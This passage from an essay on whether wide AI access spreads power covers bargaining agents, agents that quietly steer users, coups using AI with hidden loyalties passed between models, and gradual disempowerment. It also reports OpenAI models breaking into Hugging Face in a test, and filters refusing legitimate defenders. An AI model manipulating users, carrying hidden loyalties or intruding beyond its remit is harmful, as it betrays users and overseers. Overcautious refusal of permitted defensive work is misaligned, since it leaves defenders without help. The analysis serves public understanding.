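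That is a good result for a tool that could help tenants agree on a demand, but nobody in the experiments had to carry out what the group agreed, pay for it or face an opponent who wanted to split the group. The human mediators weren't professionals. Tessler and colleagues think newer models could handle hundreds of opinions at once, but they tested groups of no more than five. They also warn that the system doesn't check facts and needs people to take part in good faith.

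Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic debate. Those relationships may matter more than the statement to a movement that has to stay together under pressure. The owner of an AI mediator could also bias it. The researchers found no sign that bias in the machine explained the shifts in opinion, but a landlord who supplied the software might take less care to avoid bias.

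### Agents that bargain for people

The boldest hope is that AI agents could bargain on behalf of many people at once. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, a factory and its neighbours could settle a dispute over smoke by themselves, with one paying the other. In practice, it costs too much to find everyone affected, agree a price and enforce the deal. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, expects AI agents to remove most of those costs. In his example, a factory proposes to increase its emissions, and the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition "in a nanosecond" and name a collective price.

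Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has a programme built on a similar hope. In its thesis, Obadia (2026) envisages agents that represent people faithfully and "cheaply mobilise, negotiate, and verify" for them.

Whether Krier's coalition works depends heavily on who starts with the legal right. Suppose clean air is worth $200 to each of the 10,000 residents, or $2 million in all, and the extra pollution is worth $500,000 to the factory. If the residents have a right to clean air, the factory must buy their consent. That would cost more than the pollution is worth to it, so the air stays clean. If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents must raise $500,000 to stop it, or $50 each. Every resident would gain from that deal, but each would gain more if the others paid. An agent that faithfully serves its owner will therefore understate how much she minds the smoke. Lowering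 the cost of bargaining doesn't remove this incentive, and a skilled agent may be better at free riding than its owner would be.

Krier calls the choice of which rights people start with a constitutional one and leaves it to democratic politics. He also foresees residents holding out for absurd prices, so he proposes a "bargaining club" that privately collects everyone's minimum price and makes the developer or factory one offer. He says members would have no reason to exaggerate because all receive the same price. That seems too optimistic, since if the price must satisfy everyone, whoever names the highest minimum sets it. Krier adds other safeguards, such as a charge on the value each person claims.

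Krier's scheme is weakest against a government, because it relies on contracts between agents that he accepts only the state can enforce. He also acknowledges a problem described by the economist Daron Acemoglu: a ruler can't make a binding promise not to abuse power later, because nobody can force the ruler to keep it. Krier hopes that public records and automated audits would discourage such abuses. His essay argues for what could happen without testing it, and the argument is more convincing for restraining polluters and noisy neighbours than for restraining military leaders.

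### How agents behave in markets

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues are more cautious about this prospect. They expect agents to make searching, negotiating and checking contracts much easier, but leave open whether people would be better off overall. When something becomes easy to do, so many people may do it that each attempt gets less attention. If applicants use AI to tailor an application to every job, for example, employers receive far more than they can read, and choosing the right candidate gets harder. A tenants' coalition could similarly struggle to get noticed if every group in the city sends the council well-drafted demands every day.

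Their chapter is also theoretical, but a few experiments exist. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, put people and language models through the same trading game. The people and the models gained about as much overall, but the models conceded more readily, while people took more risks and cared more about fairness. Conceding readily may be harmless when an agent is buying a sofa, but it is a serious fault when the agent is negotiating with a landlord for 1,000 people.

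Other experiments from 2025 found worse failures. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had models bargain with each other as buyers and sellers of consumer goods. Users with the weaker agent tended to get the worse deal, and some agents exceeded their budgets. In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market built by Microsoft researchers, customers' agents often accepted the first offer they received, so sellers gained more from replying quickly than from offering a good product.

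These simulations used models that are now old, and current models probably make fewer crude mistakes. The better agent's advantage is less likely to disappear, so small users who rely on models some months behind may lose a little in every negotiation with a firm that uses the latest one. None of these experiments tested whether agents could hold a large coalition together against an opponent, which is the evidence most needed to support the hope that small users can act together.

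### When the other side has agents too

As organising becomes easier, large groups should benefit more than small ones. Five companies could always agree on a common position in a single meeting, but 1,000 tenants could not, so the tenants have more to gain. This is probably the best reason to expect AI to spread power through collective action.

AI can, however, help small groups coordinate. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues (2020), pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Landlords may already have used software in a similar way. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that its software let landlords pool private data and align their rents. RealPage denied breaking the law and later settled.

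AI also makes it cheaper to break up a coalition. In the last row of the table, a tenant who takes part is only $10.10 better off than one who stays out, because both get the lower rent if the others win. The landlord's agent could talk to each tenant privately and offer 169 of them $11 to stay out, for a total of $1,859. If they accept, 831 remain, one fewer than the others need to feel safe, so the challenge collapses and the landlord keeps the $600,000 a year that was at stake.

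The trick depends on secrecy. A tenant who knew that 168 neighbours had accepted the same offer would see that she was giving up a $600 saving for $11. Members of an association could defeat the trick by reporting such offers to one another, and their agents could do this for them. Friendship and anger would also raise the price well above $11. A coalition also needs something to threaten with, such as unpaid rent, lost business, votes or a strike, though a strike only works against an employer who still needs the workers.

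### Invented supporters

The main evidence of a group's strength is its size, which software can fake. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. A campaign for repeal funded by broadband companies produced over 8.5 million of them, and one college student who opposed repeal submitted 7.7 million.

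All this happened before capable chatbots existed. Many of the fakes repeated the same wording, which helped investigators spot them. A language model can give every invented citizen a different story and style, and a few spelling mistakes. Once officials expect fakes, they can also dismiss 50,000 real letters as the work of one person with a laptop. Likewise, frightened tenants can't tell whether the 900 names on a pledge belong to their neighbours or were invented by the landlord's software.

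Shahidi and colleagues discuss two kinds of remedy. A platform can charge for each post, which makes mass fakery expensive but burdens poor users most. Or it can require proof that each account belongs to a different person, for example through a government ID or an iris scan. Some of these systems can prove that somebody is a real person without revealing who she is. They would need very wide adoption, and a dissident has to trust that the anonymity works, because if it fails, the police get her name. The tenants can instead knock on doors, which is slow but very hard to fake.

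### One provider behind many agents

If 400 of the 1,000 tenants use agents from the same company, a single decision by that company could leave only 600 able to take part, fewer than the 832 they need. The order against Fable 5 showed how quickly a government can bring about such a decision. Users who lose their agents can switch to others in a day or two, but the coalition may not get a second chance, because the hearing has passed or because people have seen it fail and no longer expect one another to turn up.

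Steering would be harder to notice than a shutdown. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. The borrowed agents are convenient and know the platform well, but they may guide people towards whatever suits the platform's owner. If users tried to organise a boycott of the platform, such an agent could describe it as risky, put the invitation at the bottom of a summary, or recommend a small refund instead, all without refusing to help. Because each piece of advice would look reasonable by itself, only somebody who could compare thousands of conversations would notice the pattern. Fradkin, a co-author of the chapter, works at Amazon, which has an interest in how people shop through agents.

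An association could avoid much of this by running an open-weight model on a laptop, since writing to members, recording pledges and comparing offers take little compute. Its members would still depend on a phone network and probably on a messaging app, so it should also keep a printed list of names and flat numbers.

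## Does access protect people whose labour is no longer needed?

Strikes put pressure on employers because employers need the strikers' labour. If AI can do the strikers' jobs, they lose that leverage, and giving each of them a capable AI assistant won't restore it. Some researchers fear that whole populations could lose their leverage in the same way. People would get excellent help with their own affairs, but the powerful would no longer need their labour, and that need has been the main reason the powerful have had to listen to them.

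The argument has five steps:

1. Rulers and owners have needed many people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders.
2. Because those people could refuse, rulers and owners had to offer them something in return, such as wages, schools or votes.
3. AI running on enough computers, with robots for the physical work, could do most of what those people do.
4. A ruler who doesn't need people loses little when they refuse.
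5. Giving everybody a capable assistant doesn't make the ruler need them again.

Whether wide access is a safeguard here depends on the last step, which is true of some kinds of AI and false of others.

### What an assistant does to the power to refuse

Suppose a clerk's work is worth $100,000 a year to a ministry. If she stops working, her colleagues can cover only $20,000 of it. Her bargaining power comes from the difference:

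cost of her refusal = value of the work done with her − value of the work done without her

| Situation | Work done with her | Work done without her | Cost of her refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $100,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| AI that needs her guidance | $300,000 | $60,000 | $240,000 |
| AI that hardly needs her | $300,000 | $295,000 | $5,000 |

She has full access to the AI in both cases, and the work that gets done triples in both. Her bargaining power also triples if the AI depends on her guidance, but it almost disappears if the AI can work nearly without her. These figures leave out her salary, and if she earns more than $5,000, the ministry with the more independent AI would save money by dismissing her.

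Clerks are probably easier to replace than soldiers. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work alone for weeks and can run as millions of copies. It has no body, although it can control machines. A ruler who had only this kind of AI could replace clerks but would still need human soldiers.

### Staff who can still refuse

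Employees of AI companies currently have the kind of power that the argument expects people to lose. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it couldn't run the company without its staff. (They used their power to restore a chief executive, so staff power doesn't always restrain the people at the top.)

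On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies building frontier models published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A day later the list had 1,224 names, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement, the blogger thezvi writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

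The petition won over two of the companies concerned within a day, which few petitions do. It probably helped that those companies would struggle to replace the people who signed. But Amodei and other senior executives signed too, so it wasn't simply a demand by workers on owners. The statement also made no argument about jobs or bargaining power. OpenAI paused some training that summer, but Altman said a security breach by its own AI agents had forced it to, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

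*Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the signatory list saved by akrolsmir (2026), shows that 267 of the first signatories withheld their names despite having their employers' approval. Some may have feared for their careers. In another letter, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees called for limits on military AI after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies, and that this would work only if staff at each one didn't know where the others stood. They were trying to create common knowledge, as tenants do at a meeting.

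"Pacing the Frontier" starts from the leading companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, the people who signed the document may soon be much easier to ignore.

### A coup with few helpers

Anyone who seizes a state today needs many helpers, and any of them may refuse or talk to a journalist. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways in which AI much better than today's could remove this obstacle:

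- Loyal AI workforces: a leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- Hidden loyalties: a company's chief executive has AI systems secretly build loyalty to him into the next model. That model does the same to its successor, until a government or an army installs one.
- Exclusive access: a few people keep the best AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, break into computers or plan a campaign for power.

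In one scenario, a government hurriedly buys robot soldiers during an international crisis. The robots are trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but their training doesn't specify which comes first. They may then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused. Someone plotting a coup might not need the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene.

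Refusing an order has mattered even when somebody else carried it out. In 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy resigned instead. A third official obeyed, but the resignations turned the dismissal into a national scandal. An obedient AI official would have dismissed the prosecutor without the resignations that caused the scandal.

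Davidson and colleagues recommend spreading AI, but mainly to institutions that can check the powerful. They want developers to share their best capabilities with several independent bodies, because an auditor whose AI is much weaker than the company's may miss a hidden loyalty in the company's model. They also want armies to buy AI from more than one supplier. Open models could help journalists and small research groups look for hidden loyalties too, though a model some months behind might miss those in the newest one. If robots already obey a usurper, better AI assistants will do little to help civilians.

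Their scenarios are still speculative. They say that today's AI systems can learn to deceive users only in basic, easily discovered ways, and that detection methods will also improve.

### A state that doesn't need taxpayers

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, worry less about people plotting to seize power than about governments and companies following their ordinary incentives. They argue that powerful organisations look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten those organisations' hold on power. A government that wants skilled taxpayers builds schools, and a software company that wants scarce programmers gives them free meals and laundry. If AI brings in the money instead, the government can stop building schools and the company can stop offering these benefits.

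Drago and Laine expect companies to replace staff from the bottom up, first hiring fewer juniors, then dismissing the ones they have, and eventually dismissing managers too. To the common objection that people will always want human teachers, they answer that parents may well want them, but a government with no use for educated workers has less reason to pay for schools.

### Losing influence without a villain

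In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a danger that doesn't require anyone to seek power. They argue that people keep economies and states working for them partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and boycotts, and partly, less obviously, because these systems can't run without people. In the United States, about 60% of national output pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of output, so the economy consists mostly of people working for other people.

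Competition would then gradually push people out. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments may beat one that waits for a manager to approve each decision. A government that falls behind its rivals has a similar reason to hand more of its work to AI. The companies that gain from this shift can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the shift harder to reverse.

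Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while they lose their say over where the economy goes. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford even food and housing because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts such as *Gradual Disempowerment* for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while human institutions weaken. That assumption needs defending, because data centres and chip factories depend on reliable power, trade and law, and a serious breakdown in these could halt AI progress too.

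| Account | Who gains power | What people lose | What wide access could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | A head of state, a general or the head of an AI company | Soldiers and officials who might refuse | Help others to discover a plot |
| Drago and Laine | The owners of AI and the states that tax them | Their value as workers and taxpayers | Keep people productive for some years |
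| Kulveit and colleagues | Possibly AI systems that nobody really directs | Influence over the economy, culture and the state | Probably little |

Wide access might even speed up gradual disempowerment, because this loss of control happens as millions of people and firms each hand one more decision to AI for sensible reasons.

### What oil wealth shows

No known state could do without its people's work, but some states get most of their income from oil and need little tax from citizens. If rulers listen to citizens mainly because they need them, these states should be less democratic. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviewed the research and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. He also found that it increases some types of corruption.

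However, simply comparing countries can mislead, because Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in much more than oil. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2009) instead followed individual countries over long periods. If oil wealth harms democracy, a country should become less democratic, or make less progress towards democracy, as it depends more on oil. The paper found no such pattern.

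Haber and Menaldo's data went back to 1800, and their later models allowed for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all countries in the same year, according to *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2012). Andersen and Ross reexamined the same data and models and found that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but that since about 1980 oil had clearly made moves to democracy less likely. They argue that foreign companies took most of the oil profits until the 1970s, when governments in developing countries gained control of the money.

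This explanation fits the worry about AI quite well, because it suggests that the danger arises when a government itself collects money that doesn't come from its people's work. A state would be in that position if it could tax very profitable AI companies, but not if its citizens rented AI from foreign companies, although it might still lose much of its income tax.

Oil seems to help existing autocrats more than it destroys democracies, so the evidence supports a narrower claim than the "intelligence curse". Oil-rich autocrats also treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to nine in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality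 fell only from 263 to 109.

Eibl and Hertog argue that the difference depends on how much rulers fear being overthrown. On that view, people who could rebel got hospitals even though the government barely needed their taxes. But Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and autonomous drones to make rebellion much harder. An oil state still needs human soldiers and police, so we can't learn from oil states what happens when a ruler doesn't need people as taxpayers, soldiers or police.

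### How fast could AI replace people?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades. A better model doesn't help an organisation much until somebody builds a useful product from it and the organisation changes its habits, rules and staff training. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many people to move into jobs supervising AI, so their labour would still be needed.

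Evidence from 2025 suggests that AI has had a modest effect on the employment of young workers in exposed jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records up to July 2025 and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Older people in the same jobs saw no such decline. This pattern would fit firms starting to replace their most junior staff first, but other changes in hiring could explain some of it. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect on pay or hours up to 2024.

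Both studies predate models such as Fable 5, so they can't show how much work AI is replacing now. Many experts expect far larger effects. CMS's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates warned that the changes could exceed those of the Industrial Revolution and come much faster. Their statement is a forecast and doesn't report job losses.

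Slow adoption of AI is a good reason to doubt that most people will soon lose their economic value. It is a weaker reason to doubt the risk of a coup, because a coup depends on only a few institutions. The American armed forces and police employ roughly 2 million people, a little over 1% of the country's workers. A government could automate much of their work while most offices still worked as they do today. Davidson and colleagues think that competition between countries will push armies to adopt AI quickly.

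### Votes, courts and property

People can have political power without working. Few elected governments dare to cut pensions, because pensioners vote in large numbers. Courts protect the savings of people who have never had a job. If these protections lasted, a population that AI had put out of work could vote to tax the owners and share the money.

Norway is the most encouraging example among oil-rich countries. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and it is still a democracy. But Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Strong institutions therefore seem to protect a country if it has them before the money arrives.

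Rights may protect people less if AI also takes over enforcing the law. Pensioners no longer work, but they live among people whose work the state still needs, including their own children. Elections need people to count the votes and soldiers to obey the winner. Kulveit and colleagues note that even an autocrat's police can refuse an order, and that officials use their own judgement when they apply a law. If AI systems do these jobs, a citizen's rights will depend heavily on whom those systems obey.

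### Can access keep people useful?

Drago and Laine want to spread AI, as Baker does, but for the next few years they would favour tools that make people better at their jobs over agents that do the whole job. Later they would want AI controlled by individual users, and widely shared ownership of the AI economy. Drago has a stake in this approach because he co-founded Workshop Labs, whose privacy-preserving AI he discusses in Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025).

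The clerk's example shows why this could work for a while, since AI that needed her guidance tripled her bargaining power. Drago and Laine think people will keep an advantage for at least a few years, though not necessarily forever, in work that is hard to define or depends on local knowledge. When they wrote in April 2025, the length of tasks AI could do was doubling every seven months. At that rate, they calculated, it would be almost seven years before AI could do month-long software tasks with 80% reliability. If the length doubles every four months, it would be about four years.

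The price of access matters too. One concern is a period when an AI system that can mostly replace a skilled worker costs about $20,000 a year. A company that pays the worker $60,000 a year would gladly buy the system, but she could hardly afford one herself. Open models push such prices down, so wide access could help her a great deal during this period.

Once AI can do a job with almost no help from its user, cheap access no longer helps a worker earn a living, because everyone else has it too. If anybody can rent a copy of the model for $2 an hour, nobody will pay her $20 an hour to run one. She can charge only for something the model lacks, such as a licence, a trusted name or customers who prefer to deal with a person. She could also live on income from shares or land, but access to a model doesn't give her either.

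## Does reserving defensive AI for governments and approved firms create a monopoly on security?

People who can't earn a living from AI may still need it to protect their bank accounts and their hospital's records. But the leading developers reserve their strongest security tools for customers they have approved, and they decide with the US government who can use them for the most dangerous work. Critics fear that this restriction will itself concentrate power, because a few firms will know where everyone's software is weak and everyone else will have to pay them for protection.

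### Why finding weaknesses helps both sides

All large programs contain mistakes, and some of these let an outsider read private data or take over a machine. Defenders and attackers search for such mistakes in the same way, whether they intend to fix them or exploit them. A model that is good at this search helps both groups, and its provider often can't tell whether the person asking owns the code.

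Defenders also make requests that look more suspicious than a search for mistakes. They may need a working attack to prove that a weakness is real, or help understanding a hostile program found on their own network. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* calls these capabilities "powerful force multipliers for network defenders" and acknowledges that attackers may try to exploit the same tools.

Defenders have to fix nearly every exploitable mistake in a program, because an attacker needs only one. However, defenders usually have the source code and can check the program before anyone else sees it. Whether a better model helps attackers or defenders more therefore depends on who gets it first and how quickly defenders can make repairs.

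Developers usually respond by filtering requests to the public version and offering trusted access, meaning looser filters, to people whose identity and work they have checked.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at breaking into software for a general release, so it gave the model to a selected group called Project Glasswing instead. The eleven outside launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations got access.

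The first partners found more than 10,000 serious weaknesses within about two months, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In June the company added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations that met its security requirements and where a successful attack could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

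That criterion is sensible if a company can protect only 200 organisations at first, because repairing an operating system protects everyone who uses it, including people outside Glasswing. But the criterion also favours large firms. Three of the five hyperscalers were launch partners, and a firm with 5,000 customers could hardly claim that an attack on it would harm 100 million people.

### Trusted access at the end of 2026

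Anthropic and OpenAI also run broader schemes that anyone in the security profession can apply to join. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since 6 October. OpenAI's Daybreak has had two since August, according to WAM's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity initiative* (2026).

| Tier | Who can apply | What it opens | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, studying hostile programs, confirming weaknesses | Paid plan, identity check; decision within about two days |
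| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks | Evidence of security work, background checks; two weeks or more |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Test attacks on systems such as power grids | Detailed review with the US government; no target time |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some general models | For individuals, a paid plan, identity check and physical security key |
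| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Specialised cyber models and fewer refusals on Astra | Separate approval and stronger checks |

Both companies still let customers without approval use public models to review code and repair known faults. The companies' filters mainly interrupt work closer to an attack, such as proving that a weakness is exploitable.

Access has widened quickly. In April, about 50 organisations could use a Mythos model. By December, a volunteer who maintained a free program could apply to use a newer one with a paid Claude account, a passport and a phone camera. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton, a security practitioner, describes getting approval under an earlier version of the scheme a few days after Claude refused a request.

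OpenAI's scheme is more restrictive for its best model, Astra. Blue members get the standard filters and only Red members get relaxed ones, although OpenAI says it is working to change this. Individuals can't normally join Red.

### Who is left out?

Volunteer maintainers no longer face a formal barrier at the lowest tier, but many lack time. A maintainer who works on a widely used program in the evenings may already have more reported faults than she can repair. A tool that finds more faults adds to her backlog unless it also writes and tests the repairs.

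Small security firms face higher barriers than large ones. To get Red Team Access from Anthropic, a testing firm needs a recognised accreditation or public credit for at least one recent discovery of a weakness. A firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and provide evidence of recent work. Qualifying through a single discovery makes the tier fairly open to firms, but people who work alone can't apply. The firm must also control its employees' devices and network connections, and a company with 10,000 staff has probably already paid for most of these controls.

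Firms that want to sell what they build face a further restriction. Anthropic requires separate approval for each security service or product offered to customers, and doesn't yet accept products that customers can prompt freely. OpenAI forbids Daybreak members from passing their access on to customers, but a separate partner programme lets chosen security companies build OpenAI's cyber capabilities into what they sell.

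A small hospital could probably get Defense Access if it had someone to apply. But many have no security specialist, and they can't change the code in their scanners and record systems, which come from suppliers. They need those suppliers to use the tools well and someone on site to install the fixes.

Organisations in poorer or less free countries may be unable to fix the problems that keep them from being approved. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* guide says that the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. Even a hospital that buys security keys can't change its country's surveillance laws. Anthropic's caution is understandable, because a repressive government could use a hospital's account to look for weaknesses in dissidents' phones, but it still leaves the hospital without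 help.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI system broke into Hugging Face, took login details and reached several of the company's internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's defenders wanted AI to help them quickly examine a log of more than 17,000 events.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the defenders first tried frontier models through commercial APIs, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The defenders then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which also kept the stolen login details recorded in the log on their own machines. The model helped them reconstruct the attack in hours, a job they say would usually take days.

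Hugging Face didn't name the providers that refused. Fortune (2026) refers to an unnamed model from a leading American company, while the newsletter article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names Claude Opus and Fable. The attacker was a closed model too. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the intrusion came from its own models during a test, and Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards for the test. He calls the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms software security.

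That is a fair reading of one incident, at Hugging Face. The filters blocked defenders working on their own network but didn't stop the attacker, and the defenders solved the problem with an open model from China. But nobody knows how many criminals the same filters stopped that week, and Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

It instead advised defenders to check a capable model and have it ready on their own machines before an attack. That is easier for Hugging Face, which has plenty of chips, than for a small firm. A reader commenting on the post asked whether a 27-billion-parameter model would be good enough for firms with less hardware. Another replied that GLM-5.2 itself could run on four "sparks", apparently Nvidia's small desktop computers, but nobody posted test results for the smaller model.

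Both providers later added tiers that cover responding to attacks. OpenAI introduced Daybreak Blue in August, and Anthropic introduced Defense Access in October. Neither company's guide attributes the change to Hugging Face. An approved responder would now have a better chance of getting help, although Anthropic warns that its filters may still block permitted work. A firm that applies after discovering an intrusion would still have to wait for approval, and even Anthropic's two-day target is slow compared with the few hours GLM-5.2 took.

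### The case that approval creates a monopoly

Someone who believes that these schemes will concentrate power could argue as follows:

1. Approval is scarce, so many defenders who need the strongest tools can't have them.
2. Large, established companies can meet the costs of approval more easily than small ones.
3. Approved companies learn about weaknesses before anyone else.
4. Everyone else must therefore buy protection from approved companies.

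If all four are true, the approved companies could charge more, learn more about their customers' systems and use that knowledge to stay ahead. "Monopoly" is a slight exaggeration, since Anthropic and OpenAI compete and each approves many security firms. The arrangement would be closer to a cartel or a closed profession, whose members compete with one another but benefit from keeping outsiders out.

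The economist George Stigler gave a general reason to expect this in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries often seek regulation because the state can do things for them that they can't do themselves, above all keep out new competitors. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new airline start a major network since the board's creation in 1938. Established airlines cared a great deal about each decision, while a passenger lost only a few dollars on a ticket and had little reason to campaign. This is Olson's point about small and large groups applied to government.

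Stigler's theory fits some of the current politics well. On the day President Trump signed an order for voluntary testing, OpenAI asked for mandatory testing of the most powerful models. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributes OpenAI's request to both real safety concerns and business interests, because such reviews would favour large, well-funded companies. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win rules that act as an anti-competitive "moat".

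But an industry can benefit from a rule that also protects the public. Doctors earn more because other people aren't allowed to perform surgery, and patients are still glad the rule exists. Stigler's theory is a reason to look closely at who wrote the approval criteria, but we can't use it to determine whether those criteria are too strict.

### What happened with encryption

The US government has restricted a security technology before. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the late 1990s, American law treated strong encryption much like a weapon, and companies needed a licence to export it.

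Netscape therefore offered Americans a version of its web browser with 128-bit keys, while the version for foreigners used 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every key would take 2⁸⁸ (about 300 trillion trillion) times as much work with the stronger version. In 1995 a French student found one of the 40-bit keys in eight days, using spare time on about 120 computers.

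US export controls did not keep strong encryption inside the country. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. His supporters later printed its source code as books, which could legally be exported, and volunteers overseas scanned them. From 1997 the government allowed foreign banks to use stronger American encryption products, well before it allowed ordinary foreigners to use them. It lifted most of the controls in 2000.

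US export limits on encryption, which were meant to weaken other countries' security, did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys designed for export, which could expose American visitors as well as foreign ones.

This precedent supports the critics' claims that restricted software tends to leak and that big institutions tend to get exemptions first. It is poor evidence for Stigler's theory, though, because the restrictions mainly served intelligence agencies, and the American software industry fought them and complained of losing sales to foreign competitors.

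Encryption mostly protects its user, though criminals can use it to hide, whereas an AI model that finds weaknesses can directly help an attacker. PGP ran on an ordinary computer, and its source code fitted in a few books. GLM-5.2 needs far better hardware, and Astra's weights have never left OpenAI's control. So the government or a developer could probably restrict frontier AI for longer than the United States restricted PGP, which would make the restriction both more useful and more dangerous.

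### How well each premise holds up

Approval was clearly scarce in April but is much less so now. Anthropic sets no default limit on the number of Defense Access users in an organisation. TestingCatalog reports that OpenAI was already expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams in April. Approval is still scarce for the most powerful tools, such as OpenAI's specialised models, and Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber capabilities.

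Size thresholds like the one in California's SB 53 could spare small companies some of the burden of approval. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, similarly argue that rules should apply to large developers as organisations rather than to individual models. A new developer could then build and sell a model without first hiring a compliance department.

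Such thresholds help small AI developers, but small companies that want to use a restricted model still need the provider's approval. The thresholds can also leave out dangerous models, because a small developer might release one that is very good at attacks. A size threshold for users would make little sense, since a criminal gang may have only three members.

Approved companies do learn about weaknesses first, which is the purpose of Glasswing. That early knowledge becomes a problem if they keep it to themselves. Anthropic at first restricted how partners could share their findings outside the programme. Quartz (2026) reports that it loosened those rules in May under pressure from lawmakers, one of whom wrote that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others".

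Whether a head start helps outsiders depends on how quickly repairs reach them. Let F be the number of days before a supplier publishes a repair, I the further days before a user installs it, and H the number of days before attackers have a model that can find the same weakness. If F + I is larger than H, then:

days exposed = F + I − H

The figures in the table are invented, except the 180-day head start. That is the low end of Anthropic's June estimate that many rivals would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

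| User | Supplier's repair (F) | Installation (I) | Head start (H) | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone whose browser updates itself | 60 | 3 | 180 | 0 |
| A hospital that must test updates before using them | 60 | 270 | 180 | 150 |
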